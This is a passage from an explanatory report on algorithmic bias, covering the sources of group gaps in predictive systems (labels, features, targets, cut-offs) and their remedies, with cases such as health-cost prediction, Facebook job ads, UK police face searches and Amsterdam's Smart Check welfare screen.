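| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
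| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The change made the model better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The study's best-known figures, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a separate simulation, and none of the retrained models came close to that result. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally sick.

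The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%.

Cost was a defensible target, since such programmes aim partly to save money and other developers commonly predicted it too. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost fits that aim better. Counting chronic conditions could still understate need in the group with less access to care, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

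### Features and proxies

A lender with accurate records can create a gap by collecting too little information. Suppose it judges applicants only by the length of their credit history. In both group A and group B, 5% of people with a long history default, compared with 15% of people with a short one. Many members of group B are recent immigrants, so half the group has a short history, compared with a tenth of group A. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it refuses 50% of group B and 10% of group A.

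Now the lender adds rent payments to the data it uses. Two-thirds of the people with a short credit history have always paid their rent on time, and they default only 5% of the time. The other third default 35% of the time. The lender can now refuse just that third, which is 17% of group B and 3% of group A. The gap in refusal rates shrinks from 40 percentage points to 13, and the lender makes more loans without raising its default rate.

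Organisations often respond to a gap by deleting sex or ethnicity from the data. That would have changed nothing for this lender, which never used ethnicity. Deletion also fails when other features reveal the group. Suppose a feature is present in 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and the groups are the same size. Guessing a person's group from that feature will be right 70% of the time. With five unrelated features of this kind, going by the majority is right 84% of the time, and with fifteen, 95%. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but hundreds of them together can identify many people's groups quite well.

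The choice of remaining features matters more. If the health insurer's model received only the number of illnesses, it would predict the same cost for equally sick patients, and the gap between them would disappear. Adding last year's bills would bring the gap back, because patients who received less care had lower bills. The commercial system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used detailed past costs.

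### One model or several

A single model can also work badly for a group that supplies half the data. Suppose an employer wants to predict which of 1,000 men and 1,000 women will leave within a year. A career break appears on the CVs of 100 men and 300 women. Of the men with a break, 30% leave within the year, compared with 10% of everyone else, including the women with a break. A model that isn't given each person's sex predicts a 15% risk for everyone with a break, because 60 of those 400 people leave. If the employer rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 12%, it rejects 30% of the women and 10% of the men, even though the rejected women are as likely to stay as the women without a break.

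As with the SAT scores discussed earlier, separate models would predict more accurately but would probably be illegal in US hiring. The employer could instead look for a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of break, such as a reference from the last job. It could also ignore career breaks and accept that it will hire more men who leave early.

The type of model also affects how unequal the results are. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example in which different types of loan model refuse different shares of Black applicants for the same expected value of loans. A developer who tries only one type won't find out whether another would refuse fewer Black applicants at the same expected value.

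### What training optimises: job advertisements

When an employer advertises a job on Facebook, it chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Advertisers compete in an automatic auction for each person's attention. The result depends on their bids and on the platform's estimate of how the person will respond.

An ad system that maximises clicks per dollar can disadvantage women even if they are more interested in the job. Suppose 1,000 views of a job ad cost $4 for men and $5 for women, because shops compete harder to reach women. If 1% of men and 1.2% of women click, the employer gets 2.5 clicks per dollar from men and 2.4 from women, so the system will favour men.

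For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised careers in science and technology to men and women alike in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement, although women who saw it were more likely to click than men. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the system showed it to more men because the system was designed to use the budget efficiently and young women cost more to reach.

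Delivering advertisements according to predicted interest can produce much larger gaps. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs, all with the same target audience. The audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and about 75% Black for taxi jobs. The researchers also made some images so transparent that people could not see them but software could still detect them. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that the platform was predicting interest from the image before users had reacted to it.

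Advertisers can also exclude a group themselves. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2018 complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. A platform can stop this by removing the option, but that would not have changed the results of the two experiments, because those advertisers had asked to reach everyone. People rarely complain in either case, because they don't know which advertisements they haven't seen.

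Outside tests supplied much of the evidence in two European cases against Facebook's owner, Meta. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job advertisements without selecting an audience by sex. In the Netherlands, over 90% of the people who saw an advertisement for receptionists were women, and over 90% of those who saw one for mechanics were men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had made a prohibited distinction by sex. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, similarly found Meta's ad delivery system indirectly discriminatory. Neither body can impose a binding order on Meta in such a case, but claimants can use their findings in court.

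### The cut-off: police face searches in the UK

UK police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million pictures taken in custody. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software lists the custody pictures that score above a cut-off for similarity.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured what happens at different cut-offs. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In some searches the volunteer's own picture was in the database. In others it was not, so anyone the software listed was a false match:

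| Cut-off | Right person found | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, white | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

The software's scores differ between groups for untested reasons, which may include its training data. But the choice of cut-off largely determines how many people those differences affect. Even the highest cut-off, 0.90, gave unequal results. It produced no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

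It also matters whether an auditor expresses the gap as a difference or a ratio. When the cut-off drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference between the Black and white false match rates grows from about 5 percentage points to 39, but their ratio falls from over 100 to about 4. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of the same size. The auditor should report both rates, not just their ratio.

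A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect and who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph. The laboratory estimated which groups the top false matches would come from at a cut-off of 0.70 if the searches reflected arrests in England and Wales. Black women accounted for 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the top false matches. Asian men accounted for 7% of arrests and would make up 27% of the top false matches, while white men accounted for 69% of arrests and would make up 29%. The real database is probably less balanced than the test database, so the actual figures will differ.

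Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher cut-off for possible matches, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

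That is a much larger loss than the laboratory's figures would suggest, perhaps because its photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, while police sometimes search with blurred ones. Some of the lost matches must have been wrong, but the published figures don't show how many, so nobody outside the police can judge how much useful evidence the higher cut-off removed. The Home Office and police leaders also refused to disclose the current setting. The *Summary* puts the chance of finding the right person at over 99%, which in the laboratory's test corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower.

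The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), it also announced plans for new legislation and an independent watchdog.

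Small changes in a cut-off can matter in other systems too. The laboratory had earlier tested a different company's software for live searches, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly reported that a significant imbalance against Black people began to appear at cut-offs of 0.58 and 0.56. Some police forces use 0.60 for live searches, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Scores from different programs are not comparable, so a force that changes software has to retest its cut-off.

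### What happens to people who are flagged

The harm caused by a gap in flag rates depends partly on what happens after a flag. Suppose a system that screens benefit claims flags 20% of honest claimants in group A and 5% in group B, and each check takes 20 days. If the office withholds payment during the check, honest claimants wait an average of four extra days in group A and one in group B. If it keeps paying during the check, no one's payment is delayed, but honest claimants in group A are still questioned more often.

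A review can also create a gap that the screen did not, and an audit of the software alone would miss it. Suppose the screen flags 50 honest people in each group and the office asks them for documents within a week. If 45 people in group A and 35 in group B reply in time, the office wrongly refuses 5 claims from group A and 15 from group B.

Organisations often rely on human review to correct a biased score. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had the final say on many patients. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

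The UK police require a trained operator and an investigating officer to examine each possible facial recognition match, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. Inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know this and treated matches as evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

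### Rebuilding the system with a different choice

An organisation can find out whether a design choice causes a gap by changing that choice, retraining the system and comparing the results. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for the target variable. The same method works for features, model types and cut-offs, provided the organisation changes one thing at a time and tests every version on the same cases.

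Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 checked claims that it did not use in training, half from each group. In each group, 500 claims are irregular and 4,500 are in order. The office builds four versions of its screen:

| Version | Claims flagged | Irregular claims found | Honest claims flagged, group A | Honest claims flagged, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1,000 | 400 | 8.9% | 4.4% |
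| Predicts the amount overpaid, not any irregularity | 1,000 | 390 | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Leaves out type of housing | 1,000 | 395 | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Higher cut-off | 500 | 250 | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Here the choice of target accounts for most of the gap, perhaps because group A makes more small paperwork errors that cost the office almost nothing. Type of housing, which the office may have suspected was a proxy, makes hardly any difference. The higher cut-off reduces wrongful checks in both groups, but group A is still about twice as likely to face one, and the office misses another 150 irregular claims.

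The office should judge both versions by its actual goal. The second version finds ten fewer irregular claims but may well recover more money. Measuring success only by the original target would unfairly favor the original system. The office also needs to train each version several times, because random variation in training can change the results by more than this ten-claim difference.

The comparison should include the procedure that the system replaced. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. Using an algorithm's predictions, the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people without any increase in crime. Most of the benefit would have gone to Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up the great majority of people in jail. A system that leaves a gap between groups can therefore be better for the disadvantaged group than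 the people it replaces, but an organisation has to measure whether it is.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

US law also uses this check. Even if an employer justifies a practice with unequal results as a business necessity, the claimant can win by showing that another practice would have met the employer's needs with a smaller disparity and that the employer refused to adopt it.

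*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that companies should have a duty to look for less discriminatory models before anyone sues. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and some will have smaller gaps between groups than others. A company that never looks may therefore impose a disparity that brings it no benefit. The company also has the data and can easily try hundreds of versions, while a rejected applicant usually has no access to the system.

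The main practical difficulty is telling a better model from one that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, each with a true gap of 5 percentage points, and measures each gap with a standard error of 2 points. If the measurement errors are independent, the best-scoring model will appear to have a gap of about zero. Models tested on the same cases tend to have similar measurement errors, so the apparent improvement is usually smaller, but the developer still has to test the chosen model on new cases.

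In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2025) explain why the problem also affects claimants. Once everyone's outcome is known, one can almost always construct a rule that would have been just as accurate with a smaller gap, but that rule may fit the people in the records and fail on the next applicants. They conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm won't work, and that courts will also have to ask whether an alternative was reasonable.

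There are also mathematical limits on how far a system can reduce gaps between groups without losing accuracy. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% and 20%. A perfect system would select exactly those shares, leaving a gap of 30 points. Equal selection rates would require mistakes about at least 15% of people. Real systems are far from perfect, so they can often reduce the gap without losing accuracy. Finding the best possible model can require an impractical amount of computing, but Laufer and colleagues present evidence that these limits are weak and that companies can still search productively.

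As with rebalanced training data, a smaller gap is not always an improvement, since a lender could narrow the gap just by refusing loans to more of the better-off group's creditworthy members. The company should therefore report what happens to each group under every serious alternative. It should also keep a record of the versions it rejected, since a court may later ask why it didn't use them.

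### Indirect discrimination law in the US and Europe

US law on indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, remains in force for employment, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. The federal employment regulator then began closing complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. These changes did not repeal the employment statute, which has included the disparate-impact test since Congress added it in 1991. Workers and applicants can still sue, and the class action against Workday continues. States also have their own laws. New Jersey, for example, adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools.

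EU law accepts a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The necessity test is much like the US search for alternatives, because a rule is hard to defend if a less harmful one would serve the aim equally well. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove that it did not discriminate. Kirat and colleagues found that the EU's highest court had developed this law mainly in cases about women's pay and part-time work, and had decided relatively little about race.

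Protection also varies by field. EU rules on ethnic origin cover jobs, welfare and services such as credit, but those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment and training. National law often goes further. Britain has its own equality legislation, which also requires public bodies such as the police to consider the effect on equality when they adopt a system, before anyone brings a claim. All these rules apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the delay to the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems does not suspend them.

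## Telling the routes apart and matching the remedy

An organisation that finds a gap usually doesn't know which route produced it, and may pursue the wrong cause if it runs the checks in the wrong order. It should check the labels first, because almost every other measurement depends on them.

Suppose a benefits screen treats two groups alike. Each group has 1,000 claims, of which 200 are irregular, and the screen flags 160 of the irregular claims and 40 of the 800 honest ones. But investigators overlooked 50 of group B's irregular claims and labelled them "in order". The screen flags 40 of those 50, and each of these correct flags counts as a mistake. According to the labels, group B has 80 wrong flags among 850 honest claims, a false positive rate of 9.4%, compared with 5% in group A. An office that trusts its labels may collect more data or redesign the screen to close a gap that comes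 only from labelling errors.

### One procedure

The office starts by having independent reviewers relabel a random sample of each group's cases, then recalculates its rates. If the old labels favoured one group, it has to correct the training data and retrain the system before the next step. It then adds examples from the disadvantaged group and checks whether that group's error falls. It tests design changes to the target, features, type of model and cut-off last, because a comparison between two versions is unreliable if the office has only 20 members of the group to test them on.

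| Source of the gap | Relabelling a sample | Adding examples from the group | Changing the design | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Labels change more, or in a different direction, in one group | Error against the corrected labels stays high | Gap remains for any target built on the same labels | Correct the labels or find an independent measure, then retrain |
| Too few examples | Few changes | The group's error falls | A simpler model may help a little | Collect more examples or reweight the existing ones |
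| Unusual examples | Few changes | More of the same kind don't help, but a random sample does | Little improvement | Sample from the people the system will judge |
| Target, features, model or cut-off | Few changes | Error soon stops falling | One particular change shrinks the gap | Make that change |
| Accurate record of past disadvantage | Few changes | Average scores still differ | Average scores still differ for most reasonable designs | Decide whether to compensate for the difference, and at whose expense |

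Many systems will show several of these patterns at once. The office should repeat its measurements after each repair, since corrected labels can change the base rates, and a new target needs its own label check.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a more precise way to tell a shortage of examples from a poor choice of model or features. They consider training the same type of system many times, each time on a fresh random sample of the same size. For each person, they compare the prediction most runs make with the best possible prediction from the available features.

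*Bias*, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error that arises because the usual prediction differs from the best one. *Variance* is the error that arises because individual runs depart from the usual prediction. *Noise* is the error that even the best prediction makes, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. With suitable weights, the three add up to a group's error rate, so the gap between two groups is the sum of the three differences. In this invented example, variance accounts for most of it:

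| | Group A | Group B | Difference | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 10% | 2 points | More informative features |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 point | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 11% | 9 points | More examples |
| Error rate | 12% | 24% | 12 points | |

If the groups differ in noise, a model can give them equal error rates only if it gets new information or predicts less accurately than it could. Chen and colleagues therefore object to forcing error rates to match before trying to collect more examples or better features, especially in medicine, where an extra error can be very harmful.

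One of their experiments used US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned over $50,000. The model, which was not given anyone's sex, missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and wrongly classed 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The researchers extrapolated the curves and estimated that unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives. More data of the same kind would therefore barely reduce the gap in false positives. Noise was a likely reason, since one method put it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

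The researchers then looked for where the gap was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a much larger difference than in other occupations. The available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help. A similar search in hospital records found that error rates in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

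An auditor can estimate variance by training repeatedly on random parts of the data, but separating bias from noise is difficult when there are many features. Comparing two models avoids part of the problem, because noise is the same for both and cancels out.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) check instead whether a group's mix of cases explains its error rate. Suppose a screening system errs on 20% of claims from self-employed people and 5% of other claims, in both groups. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B are self-employed, their error rates are 14% and 8%. When the auditor reweights the whole population so that 60% is self-employed, as in group A, the overall error rate is also 14%, so the mix of claims explains group A's result. But the method can't show whether self-employed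 people's claims are inherently harder to judge or the system was trained on too few of them.

Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to predict people's income and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in features explained much of the variation between ethnic groups for income, but less of it for insurance. Giving the insurance model people's ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same features were related to coverage differently in different groups.

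Neither method can detect wrong labels. Chen and colleagues explicitly excluded wrong labels from their study. If investigators label every seasonal worker in group B "irregular", a flexible model with enough data will learn to do the same, and its measured bias, variance and noise will all be close to zero. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect prediction will seem wrong 10% of the time. The auditor will mistake this for noise and may pay for new features that can't reduce the error.

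### When a fairness constraint can repair the data

Sometimes a developer suspects that records are wrong or incomplete but can't correct them. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines when training under a fairness constraint would produce the right rule despite such flaws. In its model, an employer hires from a large group A and a smaller, disadvantaged group B. The best possible rule selects the same share of each group and makes random errors equally often in both. The training data describe group A correctly, but some of group B's good applicants are missing or labeled "bad".

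Suppose the best rule is wrong about a third of applicants. Of every 90 people it selects from group B, 60 are good and 30 are not. If only 20 of those 60 good applicants appear in the data, the 30 bad ones outnumber them, and ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in group B.

Now the employer requires the rule to select the same share of good applicants from each group, a constraint called *equal opportunity*. A rule that rejects all of group B must then reject all of group A too. If group A is three times as large, the best rule selects 270 of its members, 180 good and 90 bad. Rejecting everybody would remove 10 apparent errors in group B but add 90 in group A, so training keeps the best rule. That rule also satisfies the constraint on the faulty data, because good applicants went missing at random and the rule still selects the same share of those who remain.

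When the only fault is missing good applicants, the constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β − η) > 0

where *r* is group B's share of applicants, η is the best rule's error rate and β is the share of group B's good applicants who remain in the data. In the example, the sum is 0.22. If the best rule were wrong 45% of the time, group B made up 40% of applicants and only a tenth of its good applicants remained, the sum would be −0.10, and training would reject everyone in both groups.

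Other remedies work for fewer faults. "Works" in this table assumes that the best rule is accurate enough and group A large enough:

| Remedy | Good applicants missing | Good applicants mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select equal shares of good applicants | Works | Works | Works |
| Also equalise false positive rates | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweight group B's good applicants to match group A's share | Works | Works | Fails |
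| Equalise selection rates | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equalising false positive rates fails because selecting a good applicant who is mislabelled as bad counts as a false positive. Reweighting can fail because missing records and wrong labels may offset each other. Suppose 30 of 120 applicants in group B are good, but 60 of the other 90 are missing from the data and half of the good ones are mislabelled. The data then show 15 good applicants among 60, which is the correct 25%, so reweighting changes nothing even though half the good applicants have the wrong label.

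In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where the best rule errs more often on some people than on others. The proofs assume unlimited data.

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tested a version of the result on simulated data, using a simple seven-parameter model constrained to equalise both error rates across groups. The constrained model agreed with the best rule on 84% of cases when trained on 300 examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than constrained training when the researchers removed no more than a fifth of the minority's good cases.

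The result did not hold when the groups' base rates differed. With rates of 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of minority cases. The constraint excludes the best rule in this situation because that rule selects different shares of good applicants from the two groups. The result also failed in simulations where one group had more label errors than the other, but these are weak evidence about equal opportunity alone because they equalised false positive rates too.

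A developer who relies on such a constraint therefore assumes that the groups would have equal base rates if the records were right. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some offences that different groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at very different rates. It is a poor assumption for the lender described earlier, whose records correctly showed that past discrimination had left one group with less savings.

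### When the remedy misses the source

A mismatched remedy can look successful if the organisation tests it on the same faulty data. In one demonstration, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* removed many of one group's examples and then removed the correlation between group membership and the other features. The model seemed to improve when tested on the biased data but barely improved on the original data, because removing correlations does not restore the missing examples.

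The choice of remedy depends on how the labels went wrong, and researchers who make different assumptions reach different conclusions. In experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), constraints that used the labels could not control bias when the labels were biased. Only approaches that ignored the labels worked, such as equalising selection rates, but that approach fails in Blum and Stangl's model. The same work found that biased measurement and real historical disadvantage can produce very similar statistics but require different remedies. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* concludes that correcting biased data generally requires knowing how the measurement went wrong or judging what unbiased data would look like.

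Rebalancing can also leave most of a gap in place. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, the hiring study described earlier, varied the minority success rate in the training data from 60% to 140% of the white rate. For models that used only questionnaires, this 80-point change raised minority selection rates by only 11 to 16 points relative to the white rate.

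Some remedies close a gap mainly at the advantaged group's expense. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods for reducing bias. Depending on the method, the advantaged group's selection rate fell substantially in 31% to 63% of tasks, and the share of its qualified members who were selected fell substantially in 25% to 63% of tasks. These losses may be appropriate if the group had been receiving undue benefits. But if the problem was too few examples of the disadvantaged group, that group gains little from the advantaged group's loss.

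### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid bias when it built Smart Check, the welfare screen described at the start. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials followed emerging best practice and invested heavily in the system. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

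The model used 15 features, none of which was sex or ethnicity. Before using it on live cases, the city applied it to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reviewed those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
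|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

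The evidence that the model's bias came from case workers is mixed. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Yet when it examined its existing manual process, it found that non-Dutch applicants seemed slightly less likely than Dutch ones to face a needless investigation, while women were more likely than men. The model had therefore not simply copied the current pattern. It was trained on older investigations, over half of which were labelled "worth investigating", whereas the manual process flagged only about 7% of the people it covered.

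The city responded by reweighting the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants labelled worth investigating and non-Western applicants labelled not worth investigating, and less to the rest. The figures above imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants had been labelled worth investigating. Reweighting makes sense if this difference is an error in the records, but the experts had tested the model's flags, not the old labels it learned from.

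On the earlier applications, reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as expected when base rates differ. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting increased that disparity.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those under the manual process. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

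Lighthouse Reports thought the cut-off was probably too low, because the training data contained a high share of applicants worth investigating. A higher cut-off would have reduced needless investigations, but it might not have corrected the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which remains unexplained. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants in summer 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or staff may have judged their cases differently.

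An auditor could test the reweighting by scoring the pilot applications with both versions of the model and investigating a sample of the applications on which the versions disagreed. Reviewers could check for a change in standards by relabelling cases from both periods without seeing the date or the applicant's nationality. The city also lost its comparison with case workers when the model completely replaced the manual process, and it could have kept that comparison by leaving a random share of applications with the old process.

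### Why a gap may have no unique split

Even an auditor who finds every cause may be unable to say how much of the gap each one produced. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a simple case in which a model scores male and female versions of the same application. If the model would treat the two versions alike when trained on correct labels, the difference in predicted scores is

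(men's unearned advantage in the labels) × (how much more strongly the male version suggests a man)

Suppose past raters gave men one point too many relative to women, and a model trained on their ratings scores two versions of an application that differ only in clues to the applicant's sex. Judging by the features, the male version has an 80% chance of coming from a man and the female version a 30% chance, so the model scores the male version half a point higher. Either correcting the ratings or removing every clue to the applicant's sex would remove the whole difference. If the two repairs are made one after the other, the first will therefore appear to account for all of it.

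In less extreme cases, each repair removes part of the gap. Suppose biased labels and a badly chosen cut-off together produce a 12-point gap in a benefits screen:

| | Old cut-off | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 12 points | 4 points |
| Corrected labels | 5 points | 0 points |

If the office corrects the labels first, the labels account for 7 points and the cut-off for 5. If it changes the cut-off first, the cut-off accounts for 8 points and the labels for 4. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting the joint effect separately. Here, biased labels alone produce 4 points, the cut-off alone produces 5, and the other 3 appear only when both faults are present. She compares the joint effect to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so nobody can say what share of the pleasure comes from the water.

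A common alternative is to average each cause's share over all possible orders, which gives its *Shapley value*. In the example, the labels get 5.5 points and the cut-off 6.5. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) use Shapley values to explain why a model performs worse in one setting than in another. The averaged shares always add up to the full gap, but they hide how much each cause's share varies with the order.

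The order can even determine whether a factor seems to widen or narrow a gap. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists introduced in 1973 to analyse wage gaps. The decomposition divides a difference between two groups into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics. The analyst must choose which group's link between characteristics and outcomes to use.

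Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, though the difference was not statistically significant. Men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to their death rate when estimated from the link between condition and death among women, but subtracted 0.7 points when estimated from the link among men, though the 0.7-point figure could be due to chance.

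The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets, and the change was statistically significant at the 5% level in two. With TabPFN, a much more complex pretrained model, at least one part changed sign in 76 subsets, and the change was significant in 19. More sophisticated models therefore don't solve the problem, and Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to always report results for both choices.

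Some recent methods are narrower in scope. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) splits a performance gap into the part due to different base rates and the part due to how well the model works for each group. Blau and Fariha (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, search for the subgroups where a disparity is largest and the factors that contribute to it there. An auditor can use such results to decide where to look, but the results depend on causal assumptions that the data alone usually can't confirm.

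An organisation rarely needs to know exactly how much of the gap comes from each source to choose a remedy. The benefits office can work from the four figures in the table above. Changing the cut-off takes an afternoon and would cut the gap from 12 points to 4. Correcting thousands of labels might take months, and is worth doing if the remaining 4 points matter.

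## Languages, dialects and topics missing from the examples

A content classifier can work poorly for a group that its labelled examples barely cover, much as a benefits screen can for a small group of claimants. The gap is harder to find in a content classifier because it classifies texts rather than people, and one text can involve several groups. For example, a member of one group can write a comment that attacks a second group and discusses a third.

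### Speakers, targets and topics

Which error does the harm depends on the group's part in the text:

| The group's part | Harmful error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its members wrote the post | False positive | The platform removes a harmless post in Palestinian Arabic |
| The post attacks it | False negative | The platform leaves up a threat against Jewish users |
| The post is about it | False positive | The platform hides health advice for gay men |

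Different gaps in the training data cause different errors. A classifier trained on few harmless posts in a dialect may flag harmless posts by its speakers too often, and one trained on few examples of abuse against disabled people may miss such abuse. If a developer tries to fix the second problem by adding only abusive posts about disability, the classifier may learn to treat any mention of disability as a sign of abuse.

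Platforms seldom know an author's ethnicity or sexuality, but anyone can see which groups a text mentions, so much of the research concerns topics.

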